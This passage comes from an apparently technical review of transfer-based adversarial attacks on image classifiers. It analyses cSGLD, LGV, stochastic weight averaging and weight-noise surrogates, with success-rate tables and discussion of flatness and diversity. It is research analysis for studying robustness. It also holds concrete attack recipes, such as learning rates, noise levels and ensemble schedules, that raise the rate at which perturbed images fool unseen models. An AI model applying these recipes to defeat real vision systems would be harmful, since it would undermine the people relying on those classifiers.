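An attacker who doesn't know the architecture treats it as a random variable too, and averages over candidate architectures, weighting each by its probability given the data. Gubri and colleagues simplify this by assuming that all their candidates are about equally probable given the data, so the weighted average becomes a simple average.

### Do trained networks resemble posterior samples?

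The definition of the posterior does not involve SGD, so the argument needs evidence that SGD's end points follow roughly the same distribution. Gubri and colleagues rely on two earlier results for this.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate. The weights first move towards an optimum and then bounce around it, and with suitable settings, their long-run distribution approximates the posterior. The paper contrasts this with ordinary SGD, whose decreasing learning rate makes it converge to the optimum. The targets were trained with decreasing rates, so most of their randomness should come from which minimum they reached. Gubri and colleagues argue that averaging over the minima recovers the posterior. That would require SGD to end in each minimum roughly in proportion to the posterior probability around it, which they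 do not show.

Even around one minimum, SGD does not necessarily sample from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), it behaves like a posterior sampler if its gradient noise is equally strong in all directions and throughout weight space, and if the overall noise level has one particular value.

The other result compares SGD with the posterior directly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each pattern of predictions on a test set occurred. They estimated the Bayesian probability of each pattern using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The frequencies and probabilities correlated closely for several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD.

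This supports the premise, but it concerns predicted labels in two-class tasks. A transfer attack depends on input gradients, which can differ between two networks that agree on every test label. Mingard and colleagues also normally stopped training as soon as the network made no training errors, well before training would end for most target models. They report smaller differences between SGD and the posterior that depend on the training settings, and they note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger ones when sampling networks of finite width.

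By the time of his thesis, Gubri had a version of the argument that does not need the premise. Networks trained independently with the target's recipe are, by construction, samples from the same distribution as the target. The posterior then matters only as an approximation to that distribution that takes less compute to sample. He still argues that the approximation is good and that a definitive proof would strengthen the case.

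### How cSGLD collects its samples

SGD looks for one set of weights with a low loss, whereas stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) aims to sample from the posterior, as the tutorial *MCMC* (2025) explains. SGLD does this by adding noise to each update. *BayesDLL* (2023), a software library for Bayesian deep learning, gives the update as

θ ← θ + (η/2) · ∇[ log p(θ) + (|D|/|B|) · log p(B | θ) ] + √η · ξ

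where η is the step size, p(θ) the prior, B a batch of training images and ξ random noise from a standard Gaussian. The factor |D|/|B| scales the batch up to the size of the full training set. A step costs about as much as a step of SGD, and the user discards the early steps, called the burn-in.

The noise SGLD adds is proportional to √η and the gradient step to η, so a smaller step size doesn't make the weights settle at the minimum. For a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior with variance 1, and ignoring batch noise, the weight's variance under SGLD is 1/(1 − η/4). This is 1.026 at a step size of 0.1 and 1.003 at 0.01, both close to the correct value of 1. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the same reduction in step size cut SGD's variance about tenfold.

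SGLD can still spend a whole run near one minimum. The cyclical version, cSGLD, repeatedly raises the learning rate so that the weights can leave it. On CIFAR-10, each cycle lasts 50 epochs and starts at a learning rate of 0.5, which falls to almost zero along a cosine curve. For the first 45 epochs, training adds no noise, and the high early rates move the weights to a new region. In the last five epochs, when the rate is below about 0.012, training adds noise and saves the weights after each epoch.

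Six such cycles produce 30 networks in 300 epochs, the length of one ordinary run in these experiments. On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs with three samples each produce 15 networks in 225 epochs. The noise adds less than 0.02% to the computation.

### One sampled network per attack step

Computing the gradient on all 15 networks at every step would require 15 times as much computation. Gubri and colleagues instead shuffle the samples and cycle through them, using one per step. A 50-step attack then computes 50 gradients, as it would on a single surrogate, with three or four from each of the 15 ImageNet samples. Only one network needs to be in memory at a time.

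An iterative attack can average over the sampled networks by using a different one at each step. If a pixel's gradient is positive on two networks and negative on a third, one step on each moves the pixel by α in total, where α is the step size. If all three gradients are positive, it moves by 3α. Changes that match the gradient's sign on most of the networks therefore build up, and changes that match it on only one tend to cancel. A single-step attack has to average the gradients of all the samples instead. If the samples include several architectures, the iterative attack averages one gradient per architecture at each step.

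### Results on a known architecture

The table shows success rates (%) against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 surrogates and I-FGSM. One column is for attacks that change any pixel by at most 4/255, and the other is for attacks whose whole perturbation has a length (L2 norm) of at most 3.

| Surrogate | Training epochs | Pixel budget | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary network | 130 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
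| 2 independent networks | 260 | 74.3 | 80.4 |
| cSGLD, 15 samples | 225 | 90.8 | 94.4 |
| 5 independent networks | 650 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| 15 independent networks | 1,950 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

To summarize such comparisons, Gubri and colleagues introduce the transferability-deep ensemble equivalent (T-DEE), the number of independently trained networks needed to match a surrogate's success rate. They interpolate linearly between whole numbers, so if four networks reached 90% and five reached 93%, a surrogate with 91% would have a T-DEE of 4.33. In the table, cSGLD has a T-DEE of 4.3 with the pixel budget and 4.9 with the L2 budget. For I-FGSM with a pixel budget, cSGLD's T-DEE is 3.8 on CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 4/255, and 3.4 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a much larger budget of a tenth of the pixel range.

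According to the abstract, cSGLD reaches 94% success with 2.4 exaflops of training instead of 11.6. (An exaflop here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.) The 11.6 figure seems too high. It is the compute of the whole cSGLD run multiplied by the T-DEE of 4.91, but each independent network trains for 130 epochs, not 225. The paper's ratio of training compute, 2.84, gives about 6.7 exaflops, so cSGLD still needs only a little over a third of the training compute.

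T-DEE also depends on how the attacker trains the independent networks. In this comparison, they were all trained to the end. An ensemble of early-stopped networks would probably be a stronger baseline and need less compute to train, at least on CIFAR-10.

With an L2 budget on CIFAR-10, cSGLD reaches 92.4%, but even 15 independent networks reach only 62.1%. Most of this gap probably comes from a numerical problem. If a network gives nearly all the probability to the true class, its loss is nearly flat around the image. An ordinary network's input gradient was shorter than 10⁻⁸, the attack software's numerical tolerance, for 59% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3% for cSGLD samples. The L2 attack rescales the gradient, which fails when the gradient is this short, while the pixel attack uses only the gradient's signs. An attacker could probably avoid the problem by attacking the network's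 raw scores instead of its probabilities. ImageNet networks hardly have this problem, so the ImageNet results measure cSGLD's advantage more reliably.

### Results on other architectures

When the surrogate and target have different architectures, replacing one ordinary network with cSGLD at equal training changes the result by −2.3 to +83.2 points. The largest gain is on MNIST with an L2 budget, where 91% of the ordinary surrogate's gradients had vanished. With a pixel budget, the gain for the same pair of architectures is only 20 points. The 2.3-point loss is on CIFAR-10, with a VGG19 surrogate and a VGG16 target. On ImageNet, the changes range from −0.3 to +44.8 points.

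Gubri and colleagues also attacked each of five ImageNet architectures using surrogates of the other four. For attacks with a pixel budget, replacing one ordinary network per architecture with one cSGLD run raised the success rate by 14 to 30 percentage points. Against DenseNet-121, it rose from 61.0% to 90.9%. The theory does not really cover these gains, because the surrogates excluded the target's architecture. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the variation among networks of one architecture is informative about the variation in another.

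The theory does cover targets with the same architecture as the surrogate, but cSGLD sometimes does poorly against them. The next table gives CIFAR-10 success rates (%) with a pixel budget of 4/255. The four independent networks took four times as much training as either of the other surrogates.

| Architecture of surrogate and target | 1 ordinary network | cSGLD | 4 independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
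| PreResNet110 | 72.7 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| PreResNet164 | 71.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| WideResNet | 60.8 | 68.4 | 83.2 |
| VGG16 | 38.4 | 42.9 | 70.9 |
| VGG19 | 48.6 | 38.7 | 65.6 |

On VGG19, cSGLD is ten points worse than a single ordinary network. On VGG16, it is barely better than one ordinary network and far worse than four. Yet attacks built on the VGG16 samples fool a PreResNet110 67.0% of the time, compared with 52.6% for attacks built on the four independent VGG16 networks. The cSGLD samples are evidently good surrogates in general, but not much like the VGG networks that ordinary training produces. The CIFAR-10 targets and ordinary surrogates were trained with Adam rather than cSGLD, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

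### Six ways to train a set of surrogates

Gubri and colleagues compared cSGLD and independent training with four other methods that researchers had developed to improve accuracy or estimate uncertainty.

| Method | Where its networks come from | Region of weight space |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | separate runs from random starting weights | several minima |
| cSGLD | noisy samples at the end of each long cycle | several minima |
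| Snapshot ensemble | one checkpoint per long cycle, without added noise | several minima |
| Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) | one checkpoint per cycle of two to four epochs, after ordinary training | around one minimum |
| SWAG | draws from a Gaussian fitted to the checkpoints of one run | around one minimum |
| Variational inference | draws from a Gaussian that training fits to the posterior, treating weights as independent | around one minimum |

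No method was best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, FGE overtook cSGLD and snapshot ensembles at larger training budgets. SWAG also did well, with a success rate of 92.4% against the surrogate's own architecture. On ImageNet, FGE fell well behind the three methods that visit several minima, and SWAG was efficient but did not match cSGLD or snapshot ensembles. Variational inference beat independent networks on ImageNet but not in the pixel attack on CIFAR-10. Gubri and colleagues think that low-loss paths between minima may be less common on larger datasets, so a method that stays near one minimum misses more. Each comparison used a single attack run, so small differences are unreliable.

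They also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which they describe as a gold standard for training Bayesian networks but which is too slow for anything beyond a small network on MNIST. With a pixel budget, HMC fooled a target of the same architecture 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for one ordinary network and 61.8% for cSGLD. It should have done very well if closeness to the posterior made a good surrogate. Vanished gradients explain only part of HMC's low success rate, since they affected 86% of images with HMC and 78% with the ordinary network. The settings came from a study of how robust Bayesian networks are, so HMC's prior may differ from the one implied by the target's weight decay. This is a single small experiment, but it counts against the Bayesian account.

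### Bayes or only diversity?

Averaging the gradients of different networks should help even if the networks are not posterior samples. In the gradient model from the section on robust and non-robust datasets, suppose each surrogate's gradient has a part of length 1 shared with the target and a part of length 2 specific to that surrogate. Its cosine with the shared direction is then 0.45. Averaging K networks whose specific parts are unrelated shrinks the specific part by a factor of √K, which raises the cosine to 0.71 for four networks and 0.89 for fifteen. If the specific parts have a correlation of 0.5, fifteen networks only reach 0.56. The benefit therefore depends on the gradients sharing a part with the target and otherwise differing from one another, however the networks were obtained.

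Experiments that varied cSGLD's settings fit this model. On CIFAR-10, Gubri found that the success rate rose clearly over the first five cycles and levelled off after eight. Taking ten samples per cycle instead of one made little difference, and all the results were within about two points of each other. Samples from the same cycle presumably have similar specific parts, so adding more of them cancels little of those parts.

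Snapshot ensembles test the Bayesian ingredient more directly, because they use the same kind of cycle as cSGLD without the added noise that makes it a posterior sampler. They were competitive with cSGLD on ImageNet. With SWAG too, variety among the networks helped, but fitting an explicit posterior to them did not. The average of SWAG's checkpoints, used as a single surrogate, reached only 70.5% on CIFAR-10, and sampling around that average raised the rate to 92.4%. But in preliminary experiments, Gubri found that samples from the fitted Gaussian transferred slightly worse than the checkpoints.

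The probabilistic argument is still useful because it implies that an attacker who knows the architecture should want variety among networks that the target's own training could have produced. The VGG results support this, since four independent networks did much better there than 30 cSGLD samples. However, these results do not support the claim that the posterior is a good substitute for the target's distribution.

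The quality of the individual samples could also matter, because cSGLD saves its networks soon after the learning rate falls, which is when an ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogate transfers best. However, samples from the first cycle alone reached 76.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as one fully trained network (78.1%). Most of cSGLD's advantage over that network therefore came from combining cycles, although the first cycle took only a sixth of the training.

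Flatness is harder to separate from the Bayesian explanation. As *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* notes, posterior sampling favors minima with more Bayesian evidence, which depends on a minimum's width as well as its depth. Of two equally deep one-dimensional minima with curvatures of 1 and 4, the flatter one holds twice as much probability, and the ratio doubles with each added dimension that differs in the same way. A good posterior sampler should therefore often land in flat regions. Gubri and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of their samples, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from flatness and how much from variety. LGV, which collects checkpoints at a constant learning rate high enough to lower their accuracy, allows a closer look at both.

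## Collecting and averaging weights along a high-learning-rate path

LGV builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an older way of combining checkpoints. SWA averages each weight across the checkpoints to produce a single network, whereas an ensemble keeps several networks and combines their outputs or gradients. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced SWA in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* to make classifiers more accurate with almost no extra computation during training.

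### Why the average lies in a flatter place

SWA starts from a network that has finished, or nearly finished, ordinary training. It continues with SGD at a learning rate that either stays constant or repeatedly falls and jumps back up, saves the weights once per epoch or cycle, and averages them. If the network has batch normalization layers, one more pass through the training images recomputes their means and variances, because the averaged network never ran during training.

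At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around the low-loss region without settling in its middle. Suppose each of a million weights fluctuates around the center with a standard deviation of 0.01. These small deviations add up, so a typical checkpoint lies about 10 from the center, and almost none lie much closer. The average of 40 independent checkpoints lies only about 1.6 from the center. Averaging had a large effect when Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet from scratch at a constant rate of 0.05. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, and their average was 81.7% accurate.

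This explains why the average has a lower loss than the checkpoints, but not why it is flatter. In a quadratic bowl, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so no point is flatter than any other. The average is flatter only if the curvature increases towards the edge of the bowl. If the loss is w⁴, for example, the curvature is 12w², which is 12 at w = 1 but about 0.3 at w = 0.16.

The loss surfaces of real networks seem to have this shape. Izmailov and colleagues found that along the line from the SWA solution to the ordinary SGD solution, the training loss stays low over a wide stretch and rises steeply near the SGD end. The SGD solution had a slightly lower training loss, but the SWA solution did better on new images. They attribute this to a shift between the training loss and test error surfaces. A small shift has less effect on a point in the middle of a flat region than on one at the edge,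 which may end up where the error is high.

### An ordinary SWA surrogate

In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from the last quarter of their standard training run. The averaged model's success rates were 20.83% on ImageNet and 60.26% on CIFAR-10, only three and four points higher, respectively, than the final checkpoint's.

They attribute the small gain to SWA staying in the same basin of the loss surface as SGD. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, count two networks as in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. They found no loss barrier between the SWA and SGD solutions, but a high one between the SAM and SGD solutions. So SWA can find a better point in the basin SGD reached, while SAM can end up in a different basin, which may be better for transfer.

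Sharpness alone would not predict SAM's lead over SWA. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, Kaddour and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of an SGD-trained wide ResNet was about 2.5 times that of the SWA and SAM versions. If the surrogates behave similarly, SWA and SAM make them about equally flat by this measure. Yet SAM with its usual radius reached 77.3% on CIFAR-10, 17 points more than SWA. Either the choice of basin matters apart from its flatness, or the largest eigenvalue does not measure the kind of flatness that helps transfer.

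The learning rate is a simpler reason for SWA's small gain. The last quarter of training comes after both learning-rate drops, when the CIFAR-10 rate is 0.001. Izmailov and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.01 on the same dataset and recommend a value between the highest and lowest rates of ordinary training. At 0.001, the checkpoints probably differ so little that their average is close to each of them. The CIFAR-10 checkpoints also come from after transfer has declined. One could test this by averaging checkpoints from the same network at several constant rates.

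### Ten more epochs at a high learning rate

LGV collects its checkpoints at a high learning rate. Gubri and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 that has completed 130 epochs of ordinary ImageNet training. They train it for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of the original training, and save the weights four times per epoch. This produces 40 sets of weights and takes less than 8% of the compute used for the original training. Training for five extra epochs instead of ten works nearly as well against most targets.

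The attack runs I-FGSM with one of the 40 networks at each step, as with the cSGLD samples. An attacker who can store only one network can instead use LGV-SWA, the average of the 40 sets of weights.

The table gives success rates (%) at a budget of 4/255. The last column averages all eight targets.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v1 | Inception v3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
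| One ordinary network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| The same network with random weight noise | 60.6 | 22.9 | 13.9 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| Averaged model (LGV-SWA) | 84.9 | 44.2 | 31.5 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| Full LGV set | 95.4 | 69.3 | 58.1 | 25.3 | 70.9 |

The averaged model more than doubles the success rate of the network it came from, whereas ordinary SWA added only three points on ImageNet. Averaging accounts for about four fifths of LGV's total gain against another ResNet-50, but only about a third against Inception v3, where the rest comes from using the networks separately. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since the averaged model leaves little room for improvement on the ResNet-50. But there is plenty of room on Inception v1, and going from the averaged model to the full set adds more than averaging did there too.

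LGV lowers the surrogate's accuracy from 76.1% to 72.2% for the averaged model and 70.8% for the 40 networks combined. By contrast, when Izmailov and colleagues ran SWA for ten epochs on a pretrained ResNet-50 with a cyclical learning rate, accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97%. The two procedures are nearly the same, so the learning-rate schedule that suits transfer attacks seems to be more aggressive than the one that suits classification.

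LGV works well with learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and the exact value matters little within that range. Gubri and colleagues suspect that much lower rates produce networks whose gradients are too similar to those of the initial network. At a rate of 1, training becomes chaotic and the success rate on the ResNet-50 target falls from 95% to 9%.

They argue that a learning rate of 0.05 is high enough to carry the weights out of the initial minimum, because the training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs. If so, LGV avoids the confinement they blame for SWA's weak results. But the loss would also jump if the weights moved higher within the same basin. When they interpolated between the averaged model and the initial network, the best surrogate for ResNet-family targets was 15% to 54% of the way towards the initial network, and the loss on ordinary images looked flat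 there. If the loss is also low along the rest of the line, both networks are in one basin by Kaddour and colleagues' definition. Averaging could then greatly improve transfer without a change of basin, and SWA's low learning rate would be the more likely reason for its small gain.

### Random directions in weight space

The random-noise row is a control. LGV moves the weights away from the initial network, and almost any movement might help if the attack uses a different network at each step. Gubri and colleagues tested this by adding independent Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.005) to every weight, with fresh noise at each attack step. The success rate rose on all eight targets, by 1.1 to 20.8 points, with no extra training.

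Adding Gaussian noise directly to the input gradient did not help at any strength they tried. The difference lies in the directions in which the noise pushes. If e is the weight noise and J holds the derivatives of the input gradient with respect to the weights, then to first order

∇ₓL(x; w + e) ≈ ∇ₓL(x; w) + J·e

Weight noise changes the input gradient most in the directions where the gradient is most sensitive to the weights. The gradients of two neighboring networks also differ most in those directions, so averaging over the noise should weaken the parts of the gradient that depend on one exact set of weights. Noise added directly to the gradient is equally strong in all directions and carries no information about the network.

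Shifting the network along one fixed random direction for the whole attack did not improve transfer for any of the ten directions tested. So the gain comes from changing the network between steps, and the same is true of LGV's checkpoints.

### The misalignment hypothesis

Gubri and colleagues attribute LGV's success partly to flatness. They conjecture that the surrogate's loss is shifted relative to the target's loss in input space, which they call the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis. This extends Izmailov and colleagues' argument from the weights to the image.

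Suppose the surrogate's loss peaks at some perturbed image and falls by ½·h·d² at distance d from it, where h is the curvature. If the target's loss has the same peak shifted by s, a perturbation that reaches the surrogate's peak leaves the target's loss ½·h·s² below its maximum. With s = 0.5, this shortfall is 5 for a sharp peak with h = 40 and 0.5 for a flat one with h = 4.

A flat peak can be the worse choice if it is lower. Suppose the sharp peak has a loss of 6 and the flat one a loss of 4. With a shift of 0.5, the target's loss is 1 at the image from the sharp peak and 3.5 at the image from the flat one. With a shift of 0.1, the losses are 5.8 and 3.98, so the sharp peak is better. Flatness should therefore help most when the shift is large, as long as the surrogate and target losses still have the same peaks. Gubri and colleagues consider a simple shift most plausible when the surrogate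 and target share an architecture or belong to the same family.

The formula also treats the target as a shifted copy of the surrogate, which cannot be literally true, because the target is an ordinary network whose sharp peaks remain when the surrogate is flattened. The hypothesis requires loss surfaces to have both broad peaks that many networks share and narrow peaks that differ between networks. A flat surrogate would then help because it lacks the narrow peaks, so the attack climbs towards a broad one.

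### Measuring flatness in both spaces

Gubri and colleagues measured the Hessian of the three kinds of surrogate on 10,000 training images. The last column gives the rise in training loss when the weights move a distance of 100 in a random direction.

| Surrogate | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 |
| One network from the LGV set | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 |
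| Averaged model | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 |

If the loss is quadratic, a random step of length d raises it by about d²/2 times the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights (about 25.6 million). For d = 100, this gives a rise of 0.36 for the averaged model, which is close to the measured value, and 3.2 for the ordinary network, which is less than half the measured value. So the ordinary network's loss rises steeply further out, which its Hessian does not capture, as the wall-shaped loss of Izmailov and colleagues would suggest.

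As in the CIFAR-10 measurements, changes in the size of the weights before batch normalization layers could explain some of these differences. Weights about 1.8 times as large would explain the whole fall from 558 to 168, but Gubri and colleagues do not report the size of the weights. This effect cannot explain the further fall to 30, because averaging several sets of weights never gives a layer larger weights than those sets have on average.

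To examine flatness in input space, the LGV paper plotted the loss of each surrogate and target, averaged over 500 images, on a plane defined for each image by three points: the original image, the adversarial image computed on the LGV set and the one computed on the ordinary network. The ordinary network had a high, narrow peak, which attracts gradient ascent, while LGV had a broad one. The contours of the ResNet-50 target resembled those of the LGV set but were shifted, as the hypothesis predicts.

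The full set should have a smoother surface than a single network in any case, because its loss is an average over 40 networks. The averaged model is a better comparison because it is also a single network. Its adversarial images also lay on broader peaks than those of the ordinary network. However, the plots show only two of about 150,000 dimensions, and the researchers chose the planes to pass through the adversarial images.

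### Flatter networks that transfer worse

Gubri and colleagues attacked each of the 40 networks in the LGV set separately and found that the initial network, from which the run had started, was generally a better surrogate. None of the 40 was consistently better. *LRS* (2023), which fine-tunes surrogates with a limit on how abruptly they can respond to changes in the input, also reports that a single LGV network transfers worse. Under the misalignment hypothesis, a single LGV network should be the better surrogate, because it is flatter than the initial network in weight space and the adversarial images computed on it lie on broader peaks in input space.

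Flatness is not enough, at least at this level. The networks' largest eigenvalues vary widely, with a mean of 168 and a standard deviation of 127, so some networks may be nearly as sharp as an ordinary one in their steepest direction. But the trace, which measures total curvature, is consistently about a quarter of the original. Some other disadvantage must outweigh any benefit of this lower curvature.

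Individual LGV checkpoints may transfer poorly because they sit high on the walls of the loss valley. Averaging their weights removes most of the fluctuation, much as lowering the learning rate does. If this explanation is right, training a poor LGV checkpoint for one more epoch at a tenth of the learning rate should make it about as good a surrogate as the averaged model. Gubri and colleagues did not try this, though it would take little compute.

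The averaged model may also do well because it behaves like an ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues showed that, for nearby networks, averaging the weights gives almost the same output as averaging the outputs. For example, suppose a network outputs w², and two copies have w = 0.9 and w = 1.1. Their outputs are 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01, while a network with the average weight of 1 outputs 1. The two outputs differ by 0.4, but their average differs from the output at the average weight by only 0.01. In the researchers' test, the averaged network predicted the same class as the ensemble for 95.3% of images, while consecutive members of the ensemble agreed on at most 87.3%.

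Gubri and colleagues derive the same result for input gradients. To first order, the gradient of the averaged model equals the average gradient of the 40 networks, because the networks' deviations from the mean weights sum to zero. The averaged model therefore gets some of the benefit of variety despite being a single network. In the gradient model from earlier sections, suppose that each LGV network has a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 3, so its cosine with the shared direction is 0.32. An ordinary network, with a specific part of length 2, has a cosine of 0.45. But the average of 40 LGV gradients reaches 0.90 if their specific parts are unrelated, and 0.58 if they have a correlation of 0.2.

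This reading explains why the members are poor surrogates while their average is a good one, which flatness alone does not explain. The averaged model's success is the strongest evidence for flatness in these experiments, but on this reading it could also be due to variety. The averaged model has the lowest sharpness of the three and comes closest to the average gradient of many networks. Its approximation of that gradient is far from exact, since the full set beats the averaged model by 20 points on average.

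*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that, on CIFAR-10, one surrogate trained with SAM and a second regularizer transferred better than an LGV set collected from an ordinary network. The paper concludes that the large region LGV explores may not be a deciding factor in transfer, because one good surrogate can beat an ensemble of poor ones.

### Which directions in weight space help

Since flatness could not explain everything, Gubri and colleagues examined the directions in which the 40 networks differ from their average. These deviations span a subspace of at most 39 dimensions, out of more than 25 million. They built new sets of surrogates by adding different deviations to the same averaged model. The table gives success rates (%) at 4/255.

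| Deviations added to the averaged model | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| Random, in the whole weight space | 90.2 | 13.5 | 55.8 |
| Random, within the LGV subspace | 96.0 | 23.5 | 70.0 |
| From an LGV run on another network | 94.3 | 18.7 | 64.6 |
| Its own | 95.4 | 25.3 | 70.9 |

Random mixtures of the 40 deviations do almost as well as the saved networks. The exact points that SGD visited are therefore not important, and an attacker could generate a new surrogate from the subspace for each attack step. Random directions in the whole weight space help much less, even though the researchers tuned the size of the noise separately. The best noise size was twice as large around the averaged model as around an ordinary network. This fits the Hessian measurements, since weights can move further in a flatter region before the loss rises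 much.

To find out which directions within the subspace matter, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the 40 networks vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They restricted the networks to the first few of these directions and added the others step by step. Using no directions makes every network equal to the averaged model, and using all of them restores the original networks.

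Against the ResNet-50 target, the success rate rose almost in proportion to the share of variance that the directions covered. Against Inception v3, every direction contributed about equally, regardless of how much the networks varied along it. A direction with 20% of the variance would supply about two of the 10.5 points that separate the averaged model from the full set on the ResNet-50, but only about a third of a point of the 13.1 on Inception v3. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell between these two targets. Possibly, separately trained ResNet-50s differ in the same directions in which one ResNet-50 varies most under SGD, while an Inception network differs from all of them in ways that no direction in the subspace represents particularly well.

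In the last experiment, Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second ResNet-50, trained from different random starting weights, and added its deviations to the averaged model of the first. As the table shows, the resulting set did better than random noise but worse than the original set. They also added the deviations to an ordinary network. At full size the deviations were too large, but at half size they raised the average success rate to 40.7%, compared with about 31% for random noise. They conclude that the subspace has generic properties that are useful around different solutions.

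That conclusion is surprising because the weights of two separately trained networks do not correspond to each other. The tenth filter in a layer may detect edges in one network and a texture in the other, so adding the first network's deviation for that filter to the second network should be close to adding random noise. Only the first and last layers obviously correspond, through the color channels and the classes.

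A more modest explanation is that the deviations carry over the right amount of noise for each layer. The random baseline adds noise of the same size to every weight, whether the layer's weights are large or small. LGV deviations vary in size between layers and filters, and they vary in a similar way for any two networks with the same architecture and training recipe. A fairer baseline would be random noise with the same size in each layer as the LGV deviations. If this baseline performed as well as the transplanted deviations, their advantage would come from scale, and only the remaining gap to the original set, about six points, would depend on particular directions.

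### Later methods that use a training run

Several later methods also take surrogates from a training run but change where it starts or how training continues. The fine-tuning in *LRS* produces better checkpoints than a high learning rate alone. When the attack used a different checkpoint at every step, as in LGV, *LRS* beat LGV by 6.7 points. This supports the view that the quality of individual networks matters as well as their variety.

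*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) argues that earlier methods limited the variety of their surrogates by always starting from pretrained weights. Its method collects intermediate weights from two kinds of training run, one starting from a pretrained face-recognition model and the other from random weights. The paper's objection also applies to LGV, whose results on the two Inception networks suggest that the limitation is real. Against both networks, LGV's success rate peaked before the 50th attack step, so the perturbations were overfitting to the ResNet-50 surrogates.

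An attack can also collect checkpoints from more than one architecture. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ensemble attacks, including CSA, a 2025 method that uses several checkpoints from one model's training. With I-FGSM, CSA reached an average success rate of 42.3% on eight convolutional networks and 32.9% on nine transformers, compared with 27.6% and 20.3% for a simple ensemble. The paper's own method reached 51.0% and 46.7%. It combines convolutional networks and transformers, and merges the gradients from the image areas a surrogate attends to with those from the areas it ignores, which the other kind of network often attends to.

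Using different architectures as surrogates does not guarantee transfer either if they are all of the same kind. In the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the baseline attack on four convolutional architectures at once fooled those four networks more than 99% of the time but a standard vision transformer only 32.2% of the time.

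## Random weight noise and Bayesian fine-tuning

Gubri and colleagues used random weight noise only as a control for LGV, but it can also be used as an attack. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) drew new surrogate weights at every attack step from a Gaussian centered on the trained weights w. They spread the noise equally in all directions, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, because an attacker can't know where the target's weights lie. They justified the sampling in the same Bayesian terms as the cSGLD work, using the Gaussian to approximate the posterior.

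This Gaussian is a poor model of the target. The weights of separately trained networks do not correspond to each other, so a narrow Gaussian around one network assigns almost no probability to another. The samples are better thought of as slightly damaged copies of a single surrogate.

### How much noise to add

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding random noise to the weights raised the average I-FGSM success rate on six other architectures from 43.06% to 57.36%. The best σ was 0.012, and the attack needed no extra training.

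To see why noise helps, take the loss L(x; w) at one perturbed image x. Averaged over the noise, it is approximately

L(x; w) + ½σ² · trace(H)

where H is the Hessian with respect to the weights, computed at that image. If the image has a high loss only for the exact weights w, then w is at a peak of this loss in weight space. The curvature there is negative, so averaging lowers the loss. An attack on the average therefore favors perturbations that still work when the weights change.

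If σ is very small, the sampled networks have nearly the same input gradient, so the attack barely differs from an ordinary one. If σ is too large, the samples stop working as classifiers. For a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights, noise with σ = 0.02 moves the weights a total distance of about 100. In their LGV measurements, Gubri and colleagues found that a random move of that length raised an ordinary network's training loss by 6.67, while guessing among a thousand classes gives a loss of 6.9. At σ = 0.005, the Hessian trace they measured predicts a rise of only 0.2.

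### Deriving the fine-tuning objective

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned w so that the networks around it would classify well. With L(w) as the average training loss, the natural objective is the expected loss under weight noise:

minimize E[ L(w + e) ] over w, with e drawn from the Gaussian

Estimating this average would require several noisy networks at each training step. To save computation, they replaced it with the worst loss in a confidence region, which contains all shifts whose probability density is above some threshold. The density of this Gaussian depends only on the length of e, so the region is a ball. If λ is its radius, the objective is the same as SAM's, with λ in place of ρ. The same linear approximation as in SAM then gives the worst shift:

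e* = λ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

Substituting e* into the linear approximation gives L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. The gradient of this expression is ∇L(w) + He*, where H is now the Hessian of the training loss. The researchers estimated the Hessian term with finite differences, using a small constant γ:

He* ≈ [ ∇L(w + γe*) − ∇L(w) ] / γ

Suppose γ = 0.1 and one component of the gradient is 2.0 at w and 2.3 at w + 0.1e*. That component of He* is then about 3, and the update uses 2 + 3 = 5.

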